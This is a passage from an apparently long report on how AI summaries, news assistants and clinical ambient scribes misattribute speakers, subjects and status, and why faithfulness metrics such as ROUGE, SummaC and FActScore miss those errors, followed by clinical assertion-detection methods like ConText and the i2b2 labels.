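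Three of the paper's authors also tried a prototype in three conversations. They made 13 spoken corrections, which took up 7.8% of the total time, and the prototype detected nine of them. These results give some idea of the effort involved, but little evidence of how well the system would work for other people.

### What a summarizing model can repair

A bad transcript does not always lead to a bad summary. Cornell and colleagues also compared summaries made from different challenge systems' transcripts of office meetings, which lasted about six minutes and had four to eight people. Their error rate counts a word as wrong if it appears under the wrong speaker. The most accurate systems had error rates of around 11%, but summaries from systems with rates above 50% could be roughly as good. Cornell and colleagues attribute this to language models' ability to handle errors in their input.

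This is good evidence that models can repair a lot, but it doesn't show that every claim stayed with the right person. A model can restore a garbled word from the surrounding sentence, but it needs a different kind of clue to restore a speaker. If the help desk transcript had credited line 3 to Priya, a model could have worked out the mistake from Tom's next words, "Lena's suggestion". But if it had credited Tom's opinion about saving money to Priya, nothing in the text would have shown that the opinion was Tom's. One wrong name may also have little effect on how a whole summary is judged, and this kind of error can't appear in a summary that names nobody.

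In the speaker-correction study, misattributed claims did reach the summaries. The simulated users made about three corrections per speaker per meeting, and even if a fifth of these were mistaken, many others fixed real errors. Each summary covered only ten utterances and had to state what each person contributed, so GPT-4o had less context and more chances to use a wrong name. Together, the two studies suggest that a model can often recover the substance of a meeting from a poor transcript but is less reliable about who proposed or objected to something.

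### Wrong speaker and wrong subject

A summary can credit the wrong person with saying something, or record a statement about one person as being about another. The second mistake can happen even if every speaker label is right, as when a patient says "My wife had a transplant" and the note lists a transplant in the patient's own history.

When a speaker says "I", crediting the words to the wrong speaker can also attach the claim to the wrong person. If the patient's wife says "I had a transplant" and the software credits her words to the patient, "I" now refers to the patient. Better diarization would prevent this error, but it wouldn't help with "My wife had a transplant", where the model has to understand from the sentence who had the transplant.

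Ambient scribes make both kinds of mistake. For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at one Californian health system about drafts from Abridge, a commercial tool. The clinicians described errors that occurred when relatives, staff or interpreters were in the room. One draft recorded a spouse's transplant status as the patient's. Another included a discussion about ordering chemotherapy that took place when a nurse came in with messages about a different patient. The account of the transplant error does not show whether the tool confused the speakers or only the subject.

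In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) studied 17 family physicians in the Toronto area who used ambient scribes. They watched five at work, had the other twelve talk through how they used their tools, and interviewed all 17. One physician recalled a man who mentioned during his appointment that his wife's leg hurt too, and the tool added her leg pain to his note. Huang and colleagues give this as an example of what can happen even when diarization succeeds. They also saw casual remarks about relatives recorded as clinical findings.

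Moving a sentence to a different section of a doctor's note can also change whose judgment it appears to be, even if the wording stays the same. Doctors usually put what the patient reports in a history section and their own conclusions in an assessment section. Some of the clinicians in California found their interpretations in the history, and one said that a draft presented the clinician's diagnosis "as if the patient said it". Drafts also placed diagnoses that patients had reported among the clinician's findings.

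These mistakes are hard to spot because the note still reads naturally. One Toronto physician sometimes found an unfamiliar statement in a draft and could not tell whether the patient had said it or the tool had made it up. A clinician who writes the note hours later may have even less to check it against.

The two studies show what kinds of error occur, but not how often. In Toronto, 10 of the 17 physicians described unwanted material in their notes, such as remarks about relatives, but that is a count of physicians, not notes. Of the 30 clinicians in California, 27 had each used the tool in more than 50 consultations, so they had many chances to see even a rare error and mention it in the interviews. The Toronto research dates from autumn 2024, although it was published two years later, and the tools may have improved since. Kuhn cites one study in which 70% of draft notes contained at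 least one error, but that includes errors of all kinds, and omissions are often the most common.

### AI answers about the news

For written sources, the broadest evidence here comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasting organizations in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each asked the assistants to use its own reporting where possible. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?"

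271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They counted an issue as significant if it could materially mislead a reader or seriously affected the quality they were rating. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. Sourcing was the most frequent problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. An answer could have several problems, so the figures overlap.

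The journalists worked for the organizations whose reporting the assistants used, which gave them expertise but also a stake in the results. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across the organizations' evaluations. Some of this variation may have arisen because some evaluators were stricter than others, despite shared instructions and later checks. The assistants also had to find their sources first, so the task was broader than summarizing a given text.

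In 6% of answers, the assistant failed to separate opinion from fact or credited an opinion to the wrong person. Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history", though its source was an interview with the Czech politician Alexandr Vondra. In another answer, it repeated the White House's explanation of how it had calculated tariffs as if it were undisputed. Both answers presented a claim as fact, as a summary does when it drops "police said".

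Outdated facts were among the most common accuracy problems, though the study gives no separate percentage for them. More than a month after Pope Francis died, three of the assistants still named him as the current pope in some answers, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Some outdated facts came from old sources. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide that sorts the errors into types, includes an answer in which Copilot correctly cited a 2023 article that listed NATO as having 30 members, with Sweden yet to join. By the time of the answer, NATO had 32 members, including Sweden. Copilot repeated the article's content without its date and so presented old information as current. A reader who checked the answer against the article would confirm the number 30 and miss the error.

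### Bad links and wrong names

The 31% figure for sourcing mainly concerns source links and combines several faults, so it is not the rate at which claims were credited to the wrong source. The table separates three of these faults from a case in which the link was good but the name was wrong.

| Fault | Example | What a reader who checks will find |
|---|---|---|
| No link | 42% of Gemini's answers linked to no specific page | Nothing to open |
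| Invented link | Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT gave plausible addresses for pages that did not exist | No page |
| Link without the claim | Perplexity said that a German news programme described Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian | A page without that description |
| Right page, wrong speaker | ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling a minerals deal "balanced and fair" | The quotation, credited to the minister Yulia Svyrydenko |

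Only the last example attributes real content to the wrong person. Someone who checked that the link opened and that the page contained the words "balanced and fair" would have accepted the attribution.

Gemini accounts for much of the 31% overall rate of significant sourcing problems. It had such problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate falls to about 18%. Gemini often named a broadcaster as its source but linked to a different organization or to nothing at all. The study suggests that asking for a particular broadcaster's reporting may have prompted this, so the rate could be lower for ordinary questions.

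Assistants also attributed opinions to broadcasters that had only reported them. Gemini credited the Belgian broadcaster VRT with the view that there would have been no AI revolution without the chip maker Nvidia, but VRT was quoting a financial economist. It also listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among Orbán's critics, although SVT had only reported what others said. This is a serious mistake when a broadcaster has to be impartial, even if the opinion is quoted correctly. In much the same way, a litigant's rejected argument becomes a court's conclusion when a summary attributes a claim to the document that contains it instead of the person who made it.

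The study does not report how often claims were credited to the wrong person or source in this way. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations, but this figure includes invented and altered quotations as well as those credited to the wrong speaker. The toolkit lists wrong speakers, wrongly credited opinions, invented links and outdated statements as separate types of error, so future studies could count each one.

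The headline figure of 45% in the EBU's announcement of the results, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), is imprecise because it includes answers whose only serious fault was a missing link. Of the answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's content, 15% introduced a significant inaccuracy into it, which is a closer measure of misrepresentation.

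There are signs of improvement. The BBC ran a first round on its own, with answers from December 2024. Between that round and the BBC's part of the larger study, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with problems separating opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%. The comparison is based on 362 answers from the first round and 237 from the second. Some of the improvement may come from easier questions, because the second set probably included fewer fast-moving stories, which are difficult for assistants.

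No later round seems to have appeared. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the October 2025 figures in July 2026, when the EBU called for AI companies to be accountable for the accuracy of news answers. Those figures describe the free assistants of mid-2025, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

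## Why general faithfulness scores miss these errors

The EBU and BBC had 271 journalists rate the assistants' answers. Developers who compare models on thousands of summaries can rarely afford human raters, so they use faithfulness scores, which a program computes from a summary and its source. The main kinds measure shared words, similarity of meaning, entailment between sentences, or the proportion of atomic claims that the source supports.

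### Shared words and similar meanings

Scores such as ROUGE and BLEU count the words, or short runs of words, that two texts have in common. They usually compare a summary with one that a person wrote, but can also compare it with the source. The simplest version is the share of the summary's words that also appear in the source. For Priya's line, "Last year the help desk took nine days on average to close a ticket", this version gives a false sentence a higher score than a true one.

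| Summary sentence | Faithful? | Words found in Priya's line | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The help desk takes nine days on average to close a ticket. | No | 11 of 12 | 92% |
| Closing a ticket took the help desk an average of nine days last year. | Yes | 11 of 14 | 79% |

The wrong tense adds one unmatched word, while the harmless rewording adds three. Leaving out "last year", "probably" or "police said" doesn't lower the score, because the program only looks up words that are in the summary. Swapping two names can also leave the score unchanged, since "Lena suggested the move and Tom questioned the costs" has exactly the same words as "Tom suggested the move and Lena questioned the costs".

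Embedding scores were designed to penalize rewording less. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers (an embedding) that reflects its meaning in context, so "large" and "big" get similar numbers. BERTScore, a well-known example, matches each word of the summary with the most similar word of the source and averages the similarities. This helps with paraphrases, but changing "took" to "takes" also has little effect on the score, because the two words are close in meaning and the rest of the sentence still matches. Dropping a hedge has little effect because the average includes only words that appear in the summary.

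*TRUE* compares checkers on datasets that include PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. In one pair, Tommy Lee produces some tracks and Michael Beinhorn plays the drums, and the second sentence swaps their roles. The table gives each score's AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen faithful text scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, or 50%.

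| Kind of score | Example | AUC on PAWS | Average AUC on nine datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Token F1 | 51.1% | 63.8% |
| Embedding similarity | BERTScore | 77.5% | 71.4% |
| Sentence entailment | SummaC | 88.2% | 81.4% |
| Question answering | Q² | 89.7% | 80.7% |

Word-overlap metrics perform close to chance on PAWS. Entailment models do well on it, so they can detect many swapped roles, at least when comparing just two sentences.

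### Entailment between sentences

An entailment model estimates the probability that one text follows from another, and a good one should detect the change from "took" to "takes". Faithfulness scores miss such changes mostly because of how programs apply these models to longer texts. SummaC splits the source and the summary into sentences and tests each summary sentence against every source sentence. It keeps the highest value for each summary sentence, then averages these values over the summary.

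Splitting the source separates sentences from the headings, speaker names and earlier sentences that determine their meaning. In *FIZZ*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2024) tested a claim about Chris Gunter against a passage that referred to him only as "he", and the entailment value was 0.09. When they put his name into the passage, the value rose to 0.83. Transcripts have this problem throughout, because speakers call themselves "I" and their names appear outside the sentence.

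Keeping only the highest value lets a summary sentence score well with support from a single source sentence. Suppose page 2 sets a launch for 4 May and page 9 moves it to June. The summary sentence "The launch is on 4 May" gets a high value from page 2, and nothing on page 9 can lower it. This makes information that the source later replaces especially hard to catch, even with a perfect entailment model.

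Averaging hides isolated errors. If four sentences of a summary score 0.95 and one scores 0.10, the average is 0.78. *TRUE* suggests using the lowest score instead, although this risks rejecting more texts that are faithful. FIZZ uses the lowest score, so it would give this summary 0.10.

Question-answering scores have a similar weakness. To produce them, a program writes questions about phrases in the summary, answers them from the source and compares the answers. *TRUE* gives an example in which an article reported claims that the wife of the French politician François Fillon "was paid for fake work", but the summary reported claims that she "worked illegally". Most of the questions had the same answer in both texts, so the score was high. In the help desk example, the answer to "How many days did it take to close a ticket?" is "nine" in both the transcript and the faulty summary, so only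 a question about the period would expose the error.

Scores can also drop when a summary's meaning has not changed. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025), Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein had GPT-4o rewrite summaries of science fiction stories, human rights judgments and computer science papers in seven ways that kept the meaning, such as replacing words with synonyms. All six scores they tested changed to some degree after the rewrites. AlignScore, which checks each summary sentence with a trained model, fell sharply for legal summaries after paraphrasing, compression or the use of logically equivalent negations. MiniCheck, a newer checker, was much steadier, but it also had trouble with negations in the legal texts.

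Mujahid and colleagues did not test summaries with a changed status, but they found that scores became less reliable for claims that resembled many parts of the source. This would probably include a claim about a diagnosis that a medical record lists first as suspected, then as confirmed and later as resolved.

Tang and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They labelled errors by type in summaries of interviews and council meetings. Most checkers were fairly good at finding invented material, possibly because it often introduces unfamiliar names and events. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were much weaker on the other types, which include wrong tense, opinions stated as fact and properties assigned to the wrong entity. Summaries about a main topic of the conversation contained less invention, and GPT-4 missed more errors in them. It passed 69% of the faulty sentences about interviews and 46%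 of those about council meetings.

SummaC, AlignScore and a question-answering score caught more errors of every type than the GPT models did. But they also wrongly flagged 15% to 47% of the correct main-topic sentences, compared with 1% to 4% for GPT-4. These results are from 2023 models with a general question about whether a sentence was consistent with the document, so they don't show how current models would do with a specific question about the speaker or the tense.

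### When every atomic claim passes

FActScore, a 2023 method for checking AI-written biographies against Wikipedia, made it common to split text into atomic claims. A language model splits the text, and a checker then looks for evidence for each claim separately. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, write out the score, which amounts to:

score = supported claims / all claims

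This constructed example shows how a misleading text can get full marks.

> Source: Ravi proposed closing the canteen, and the board rejected the idea. Mei then proposed a shorter menu, and the board approved the proposal.
>
> Summary: Ravi proposed closing the canteen. The board approved the proposal.

| Atomic claim | Evidence in the source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ravi proposed closing the canteen. | First sentence | Supported |
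| The board approved the proposal. | Second sentence | Supported |

The score is 2/2, yet a reader will think that the canteen is going to close. The summary presents a rejected proposal as approved, which is a status error. Neither claim contains the error on its own, because the error depends on which proposal the second sentence refers to.

Chiang and Lee found that the model Llama 2 13B had mixed two men in a biography of "Dick Hanley". It gave the birth year of a swimmer, 1936, and the death year of a man in American football, 1970. FActScore gave the biography 100% because Wikipedia supported every claim about one Dick Hanley or the other.

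Their alternative, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person, then checks each group against the one Wikipedia page that fits it best. A biography of John Hemming that mixed three people scored 100% on FActScore but 71% on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee had human annotators compute both scores for three models, using names that several people share. For the two open models, Llama and Tulu, D-FActScore was 8% to 16% lower. The models had received search results that could include pages about several people with the same name, so the results apply to ambiguous names and don't show how often ordinary biographies go wrong.

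### True events in a false order

The largest test of misleading combinations is MontageLie, which Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built for *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. It has 1,303 instances, 637 from books and 666 from television scripts, each with an existing summary. GPT-4o mini split each summary into a chronological list of events. A program shuffled the list, and GPT-4o mini wrote a new story that followed the shuffled order. All the events are true, but the order can suggest false causes.

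In their example, Mike hits Amy, the two break up, and Amy then goes to the movies with John. The false version puts the movies first, so her outing seems to have provoked the violence.

They measured the amount of shuffling by counting inversions, which are pairs of events in the wrong order. For *n* events:

shuffle degree = number of inversions / (n(n − 1)/2)

The denominator is the number of possible pairs. If the true order of events is 1, 2, 3, the false story about Amy has the order 3, 1, 2. Event 3 wrongly comes before both 1 and 2, so two of the three pairs are inverted and the shuffle degree is 0.67.

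Every summary has four false versions, with shuffle degrees of 0.80 to 0.90 (easy), 0.55 to 0.65 (medium), 0.30 to 0.40 (hard) and 0.05 to 0.15 (extremely hard). Less shuffling makes a false version harder to detect because the story stays closer to the truth. The model also paraphrased every true and false version with a different narrative technique, such as flashbacks, so a checker cannot just compare sentence order. People checked 200 false versions, and at least 94% met each of three criteria: the meaning had changed, the events were the same, and the text read smoothly.

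The table gives the AUC for separating true versions from false ones.

| Checker | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extremely hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, whole text | 68.8% | 66.4% | 63.2% | 58.6% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3 32B, whole text | 65.8% | 65.8% | 63.1% | 59.2% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, whole text | 61.1% | 60.9% | 58.4% | 54.4% | 58.7% |
| AlignScore | 56.5% | 56.9% | 56.8% | 56.3% | 56.6% |
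| ROUGE-2 | 54.6% | 54.9% | 54.7% | 54.6% | 54.7% |
| SummaC, basic version | 51.1% | 51.7% | 52.0% | 51.7% | 51.6% |
| FActScore with GPT-4o mini | 50.9% | 51.1% | 50.2% | 49.7% | 50.5% |

Even the best average, 64.2%, is much closer to guessing than to reliable detection. The same model, GPT-4o mini, did nearly 14 points worse when it checked atomic claims for FActScore than when it judged the whole text. AlignScore and SummaC, which work sentence by sentence, scored about the same at every difficulty level, which suggests they were not responding to the order of events. ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words, got nearly 55%, so small differences in wording may explain results at that level.

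Zheng and colleagues also built their own checker, DoveScore. It separates descriptions from events, checks each one against the source and then checks whether the events are in the right order. The final score is a weighted combination of these results. DoveScore did more than 8% better than existing methods that split texts, but this is a modest gain from a low base. Eight points above AlignScore, for instance, would be about 65%.

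Checking the order of events also solves only part of the problem. In the canteen summary, Ravi's proposal does come before the board's approval, so the summary would pass an order check. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) similarly criticizes methods that add one feature, such as event order, to a flat list of separate fact checks.

Nobody seems to have published MontageLie results for the leading models of 2026, which may do much better when they read whole texts. *Lying with Truths* (2026) describes AI agents that formed false beliefs from carefully ordered true fragments, but it studies manipulation and does not test faithfulness scores. A better model would not be enough to fix FActScore, because if no claim mentions the order of events, even a perfect checker gives both the true story and the lie 100%, and the AUC is exactly 50%.

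MontageLie's errors are deliberate, so they show what a checker can miss but not how often summaries contain such errors. They also concern the order of events rather than speakers or hedges. But as in the canteen example, the falsehood lies in the relation between claims.

### How finely to split a text

A checker could catch the canteen error if the second claim read "The board approved the proposal to close the canteen". The source does not support this, so the score would fall to 50%. Adding enough context for a claim to stand alone therefore helps, but the checker also has to verify every added detail.

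Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, proposed a compromise called a "molecular fact", which contains enough context to have only one meaning but as little extra information as possible. Their example is an AI-written text about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson that includes a claim that she won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the claim gives only her name, it could match evidence about another Ann Jansson. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" makes clear who is meant. Adding her date of birth and club would make the claim hard to confirm, because few documents about her would mention all those details.

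Gunjal and Durrett tested how often adding too much context to a claim makes it count as unsupported. They took 812 claims from ChatGPT answers and had a model add context with two different prompts. They then generated evidence that supported the original claim but not one of the other facts in the answer. The added context changed 3.9% of claims from supported to unsupported with the more restrictive prompt, and 13.4% with the simpler one. Gunjal and Durrett checked these cases by hand and judged that 44% and 73% of them, respectively, did contain too much context. Averaged across the two prompts, about 6% of all claims had this problem.

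The molecular facts method has GPT-4 Turbo identify the claim's main subject and decide whether several people or things share its name. If so, the model adds a distinguishing detail, such as a profession, birth year or location. This can separate two people called Ann Jansson, but the first step doesn't check for missing context such as "last year" or "Lena suggested", even though the definition of a molecular fact would require it.

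Splitting a summary into atomic claims can also make a faithful summary fail. Yang and colleagues found that FIZZ did better with atomic claims than with whole sentences on recent news summaries (71.0% balanced accuracy versus 64.7%). But in one case, a correct summary sentence produced the claim "The tweet was about a rocket landing", which got an entailment value of 0.33. Because FIZZ uses the lowest value, this one claim could make the whole summary fail.

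The score also depends on how many claims a method splits the text into. Gunjal and Durrett cite a comparison in which different methods produced between 20.2 and 32.9 claims per biography on average. One unsupported claim would leave a score of about 95% at the low end of that range and 97% at the high end, because splitting the correct parts of a text more finely makes the same error a smaller share of the total.

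Later work has not settled on one best size for the pieces of text to be checked. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) reviews a 2025 system that learned how finely to split text and found that the best size depended on the checker. A 2026 system that trained its splitter to suit the checker improved fact-checking by up to 6.24 macro-F1 points.

In their own system, Tran and colleagues use a model to split the text into claims and tell it to keep all names, numbers and dates. A separate check looks for any that are missing, but it counts a date as preserved if at least one claim contains it. Suppose the source reads "In 2025 the help desk had six staff and took nine days to close a ticket". The model could attach "in 2025" to the claim about staff and drop it from the claim about tickets, and the check would still pass.

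It is also unclear how much context a claim needs if the checker can see the surrounding text. *DecMetrics* (2025) argues that replacing "he" with a name may not improve fact-checking, since modern systems can often infer who is meant from the passages they retrieve. In FIZZ, replacing pronouns in both the source and the claims raised balanced accuracy from 64.8% to 69.2%, but its entailment model compared each claim with single sentences. *CLATTER* (2025) found that splitting claims into parts brought only limited gains on its own, and that results improved more when the model also had to find the relevant passage for each part. To catch status and attribution errors, that passage would have to include the heading, date or speaker's name.

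### What the tests leave out

Some tests exclude opinions before scoring. *TRUE*, for example, does not count opinions and small talk as factual information. This makes sense for chatbots, since no source can confirm a remark such as "I've never heard of stamps". Such statements caused 10 of the 62 errors that *TRUE* examined in chatbot replies. But in a meeting summary, whether an opinion was Tom's or Lena's is a fact that the transcript can confirm.

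*VERISCORE* (2024) introduced a similar limit for atomic claims. It criticizes FActScore for extracting everything in a text and proposes extracting only claims that a web search could verify. According to *VeriFastScore* (2025), the rule excludes personal experiences, subjective opinions, hypotheticals, suggestions, advice and instructions. Tom's view that the move would save money is an opinion, and Lena's idea about Leeds is a suggestion. "Lena suggested moving the night shift" is still a checkable claim about the meeting, but a model that follows the rule might discard it because it contains a suggestion.

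Discarded claims count in neither the numerator nor the denominator of the score. Suppose a summary has ten claims, and the only two errors are opinions credited to the wrong people. The score is 8/10, or 80%, if the checker counts every claim, but 8/8, or 100%, if it leaves out opinions. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses this rule through its main measure, VeriScore, with GPT-5 as the underlying model. A stronger model might apply the rule more consistently, but it would still exclude those claims.

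Tang and colleagues did count opinions stated as fact and errors of tense, so leaving such errors out is a choice. But they did not ask annotators to mark errors that spanned more than one sentence, because the task was already complex. The canteen summary could therefore pass their test too, since each of its two sentences is true by itself.

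## Clinical methods that label each finding as current, suspected or someone else's

Along with a patient's current illnesses, medical notes record symptoms the patient denies, diseases the doctor suspects, past illnesses and the illnesses of relatives. *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) gives an example sentence in which a patient denies chest pain, has a sister who had a heart attack at 45, and may start a statin if blood fats stay high. A word search would find chest pain and a heart attack, though the sentence attributes neither to the patient.

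Researchers in clinical language processing treat status as a separate task, usually called assertion detection. For each finding in a note, a program decides whether the note describes it as present, denied, suspected, past or someone else's. Researchers usually score each label separately, so their results show which kinds of status a system gets wrong. General faithfulness scores do not show this.

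### ConText on one sentence

ConText, a widely used method, works with lists of phrases and no machine learning. Chapman, Chu and Dowling (2007), in *ConText*, presented it as an extension of NegEx, an older program that handled only negation. Afzal, Pons and colleagues (2014), in *ContextD*, later adapted it to Dutch. It sets three properties for each condition: negation, time and experiencer (the person the condition is about). Take this constructed sentence:

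> The patient denies chest pain but has a history of gout, and her mother had a stroke.

1. Another program has already marked the conditions: chest pain, gout and stroke.
2. ConText gives each one the default values, which are "not negated", "recent" and "patient".
3. It looks for trigger phrases. "Denies" signals negation, "history of" signals the past, and "mother" signals another person.
4. Each trigger has a scope. These three precede their conditions, so their scopes run to the end of the sentence. After a condition, a trigger such as "is ruled out" has a scope that runs back to the start.
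5. A termination phrase cuts a scope short. Here "but" ends the scope of "denies" after "chest pain".
6. Every condition inside a scope takes the trigger's value instead of the default.

| Condition | Negation | Time | Experiencer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | Negated | Recent | Patient |
| Gout | Not negated | Past | Patient |
| Stroke | Not negated | Past | Someone else |

*ContextD* explains that the algorithm also keeps a list of pseudo-triggers for each value. These are phrases that only look like triggers. For example, "no change in the rash" contains "no", but the patient has a rash.

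ConText relies heavily on small words such as "but" to end the scope of a term like "denies", and clinicians often leave these words out. In "Denies chest pain, history of gout, mother had a stroke", it will mark all three conditions as negated unless someone has added a suitable termination phrase to its list.

The phrase lists also don't transfer equally well for every label. Chapman and colleagues reported good results for negation and for hypothetical conditions. In the Dutch version, F1 scores were 99% to 100% for experiencer, but 26% to 54% for past conditions and 13% to 44% for hypothetical ones. *Applying Natural Language Processing to Textual Data From Clinical Data Warehouses*, a systematic review, reports an overall F1 of about 90% for rule-based methods and notes that they rely on handmade lists that often need adjusting for each use.

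### "No current or past suicide attempts"

Even a tool that covers a single topic has difficulty placing events in time. *Developing a Natural Language Processing tool to identify perinatal self-harm* (Ayre, Bittar and colleagues, 2021) describes rules for finding self-harm during pregnancy and the following year in the records of a London mental health trust. The tool works similarly to ConText, looking for words about time and uncertainty within ten words on either side of a mention of self-harm.

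One record contained the phrase "no current or past suicide attempts". The tool labelled the attempts as current, while the human reference labelled them as historical. Neither label fits well, because the phrase denies attempts in both periods and the scheme allows only one time label per mention. Splitting the phrase into two claims would solve this case, but the program would first have to recognize that "or" joins two periods and not two conditions. Until then, any later step that uses only the time label will wrongly register a current suicide attempt.

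The tool's agreement with the human reference, measured by kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect), was 0.91 for negation, 0.68 for whether an act had taken place and 0.62 for time. The human annotators also agreed least with one another about time, with a kappa of 0.78, compared with 0.92 for negation. To reach that level of agreement, they needed conventions under which they counted anything in the month before the record as current, as well as a "chronic history of self-harm", since it might be continuing.

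Headings also caused errors. Ayre and colleagues had assumed that the heading "risk to self" introduced a discussion of future risk, so their rules discounted the text under it, but some clinicians used the heading for past events.

### The six labels of the 2010 challenge

Many later studies use data from a 2010 challenge by i2b2 (Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside), which gave researchers a shared collection of labelled hospital notes. *Beyond Negation Detection* (Kocaman, Gul and colleagues, 2025) uses the challenge's test set and is the source of the examples and counts below.

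| Label | Example | Findings in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The patient "became hypoxic" (short of oxygen) | 8,622 (68.5%) |
| Absent | "No evidence of diarrhea" | 2,594 (20.6%) |
| Possible | A stroke that was "likely embolic" | 652 (5.2%) |
| Hypothetical | Tablets to take if the patient has pain | 445 (3.5%) |
| Conditional | Short of breath after one flight of stairs | 148 (1.2%) |
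| Associated with someone else | The mother's heart attack | 131 (1.0%) |

A hypothetical finding has not occurred, while a conditional one occurs only in certain circumstances. A program that labelled every finding "present" would be right 68.5% of the time, so a program can score well overall and still do poorly on findings that need another label.

The scheme has no label for past conditions, so a system could score perfectly on it and still confuse an old blood clot with a new one, as the small models did in the Calgary study of pulmonary embolism. Later schemes added some of the missing distinctions. According to *Design of an extensive information representation scheme for clinical narratives*, the 2012 challenge also recorded whether an event was factual, conditional, possible or proposed.

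Scores from 2010 are not directly comparable with later ones. *Combining Contextualized Embeddings and Prior Knowledge for Clinical Named Entity Recognition* explains that the released data no longer include one hospital system's notes, which cut the test set from 477 notes to 256.

### Results by label

Kocaman and colleagues, who all work for John Snow Labs, compared several systems on the released test set. The company sells a clinical language library that includes the kinds of model that performed best. The systems included Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta that the team had trained further on i2b2 notes, and a classifier built on BioBERT, an older model trained on biomedical text. The team compared these with OpenAI's GPT-4o and commercial services from Amazon (Comprehend Medical) and Microsoft (Azure AI Text Analytics). They also quote results for an academic model from 2022.

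| Label | Academic BERT model, 2022 | Fine-tuned Llama | BioBERT classifier | GPT-4o | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 97.1% | 97.6% | 97.5% | 93.7% | 88.2% | – |
| Absent | 96.8% | 97.5% | 97.2% | 89.1% | 78.8% | 76.1% |
| Possible | 76.3% | 75.9% | 78.7% | 69.2% | 65.9% | 58.3% |
| Hypothetical | 92.1% | 91.1% | 91.8% | 67.7% | 61.7% | 76.3% |
| Conditional | 48.5% | – | 59.0% | – | – | 56.9% |
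| Someone else | 87.5% | 94.3% | 91.3% | 80.5% | 73.7% | 80.0% |
| Weighted average | 95.1% | 96.2% | 95.7% | 90.1% | 83.9% | 72.7% |

Models trained on i2b2 notes had nearly solved "present" and "absent" by 2022. Scores on "possible" have barely changed since, and no system in the comparison got above 60% on "conditional". The rarity of conditional findings only partly explains those low scores, because findings about other people are even rarer and the best score for them is 94.3%. A word such as "mother" usually identifies a finding about someone else, whereas a conditional finding such as breathlessness on the stairs looks much like a present symptom. The weak result on "possible" matters most for summaries, because turning a suspicion into a diagnosis is one of the status errors readers are least likely to notice.

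The comparison favours the trained models in several ways. GPT-4o had only a prompt, and it received notes with disguised medical terms because the data's conditions of use forbid sending the originals to cloud services. Prompts can make a large difference. In *BRIDGE*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 95 language models on 87 clinical tasks, and 91 of the models did better when the prompt included worked examples. The Amazon and Microsoft services label only findings that they extract themselves, so Kocaman and colleagues scored them on the findings that overlapped with i2b2 and translated their labels. Microsoft's average also looks worse than it should because it leaves out "present", the easiest label. However, GPT-4o and the fine-tuned Llama had an easier task in one respect, because they did not have to separate conditional findings from hypothetical ones.

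The fine-tuned Llama was less accurate when given the whole document than when given two sentences on either side of the finding. But that window may leave out a heading such as "Past problems". The model was also about 100 times slower on a graphics processor than a smaller neural network was on an ordinary processor, which matters if every summary needs checking.

Accuracy falls on unfamiliar notes. Ji, Yu and Wang (2024), in *Assertion Detection in Clinical Natural Language Processing using Large Language Models*, reached an F1 of 89% on i2b2 but 74% on Pittsburgh notes about sleep disorders. Their best result for negation fell from 98% to 50%, although the sleep test had only 15 negated findings. In their i2b2 test, ConText, a rule-based method, scored 74% on negation and zero on "possible". The zero may reflect the version they used, since the documentation for ClarityNLP, another implementation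 of ConText, lists "possible" as one of the values. *A Case Demonstration of the Open Health Natural Language Processing Toolkit* (2024) reports no clear evidence that statistical methods outperform ConText.

*Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* (Guellil, Andres and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer collection of 2,040 Scottish discharge summaries labelled for 12 conditions common in old age, such as falls and delirium. The best F1 for finding mentions was 88.3%, but it dropped to 69.2% when the models also had to identify the context, such as whether a condition was suspected, historical or had started in hospital. Some combinations of condition and context were very rare, so the models had few examples to learn from.

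### ClinicalBench and its ceiling

Stinard's *ClinicalBench* tests whether labels help a language model answer questions about real records, using 400 questions about 43 patients from one Boston hospital. Stinard's system turns each patient's notes into a graph that links the patient to clinical facts. A program with 122 trigger patterns, derived from NegEx and ConText, gives each fact one of seven labels. These are versions of the six i2b2 labels, plus "historical".

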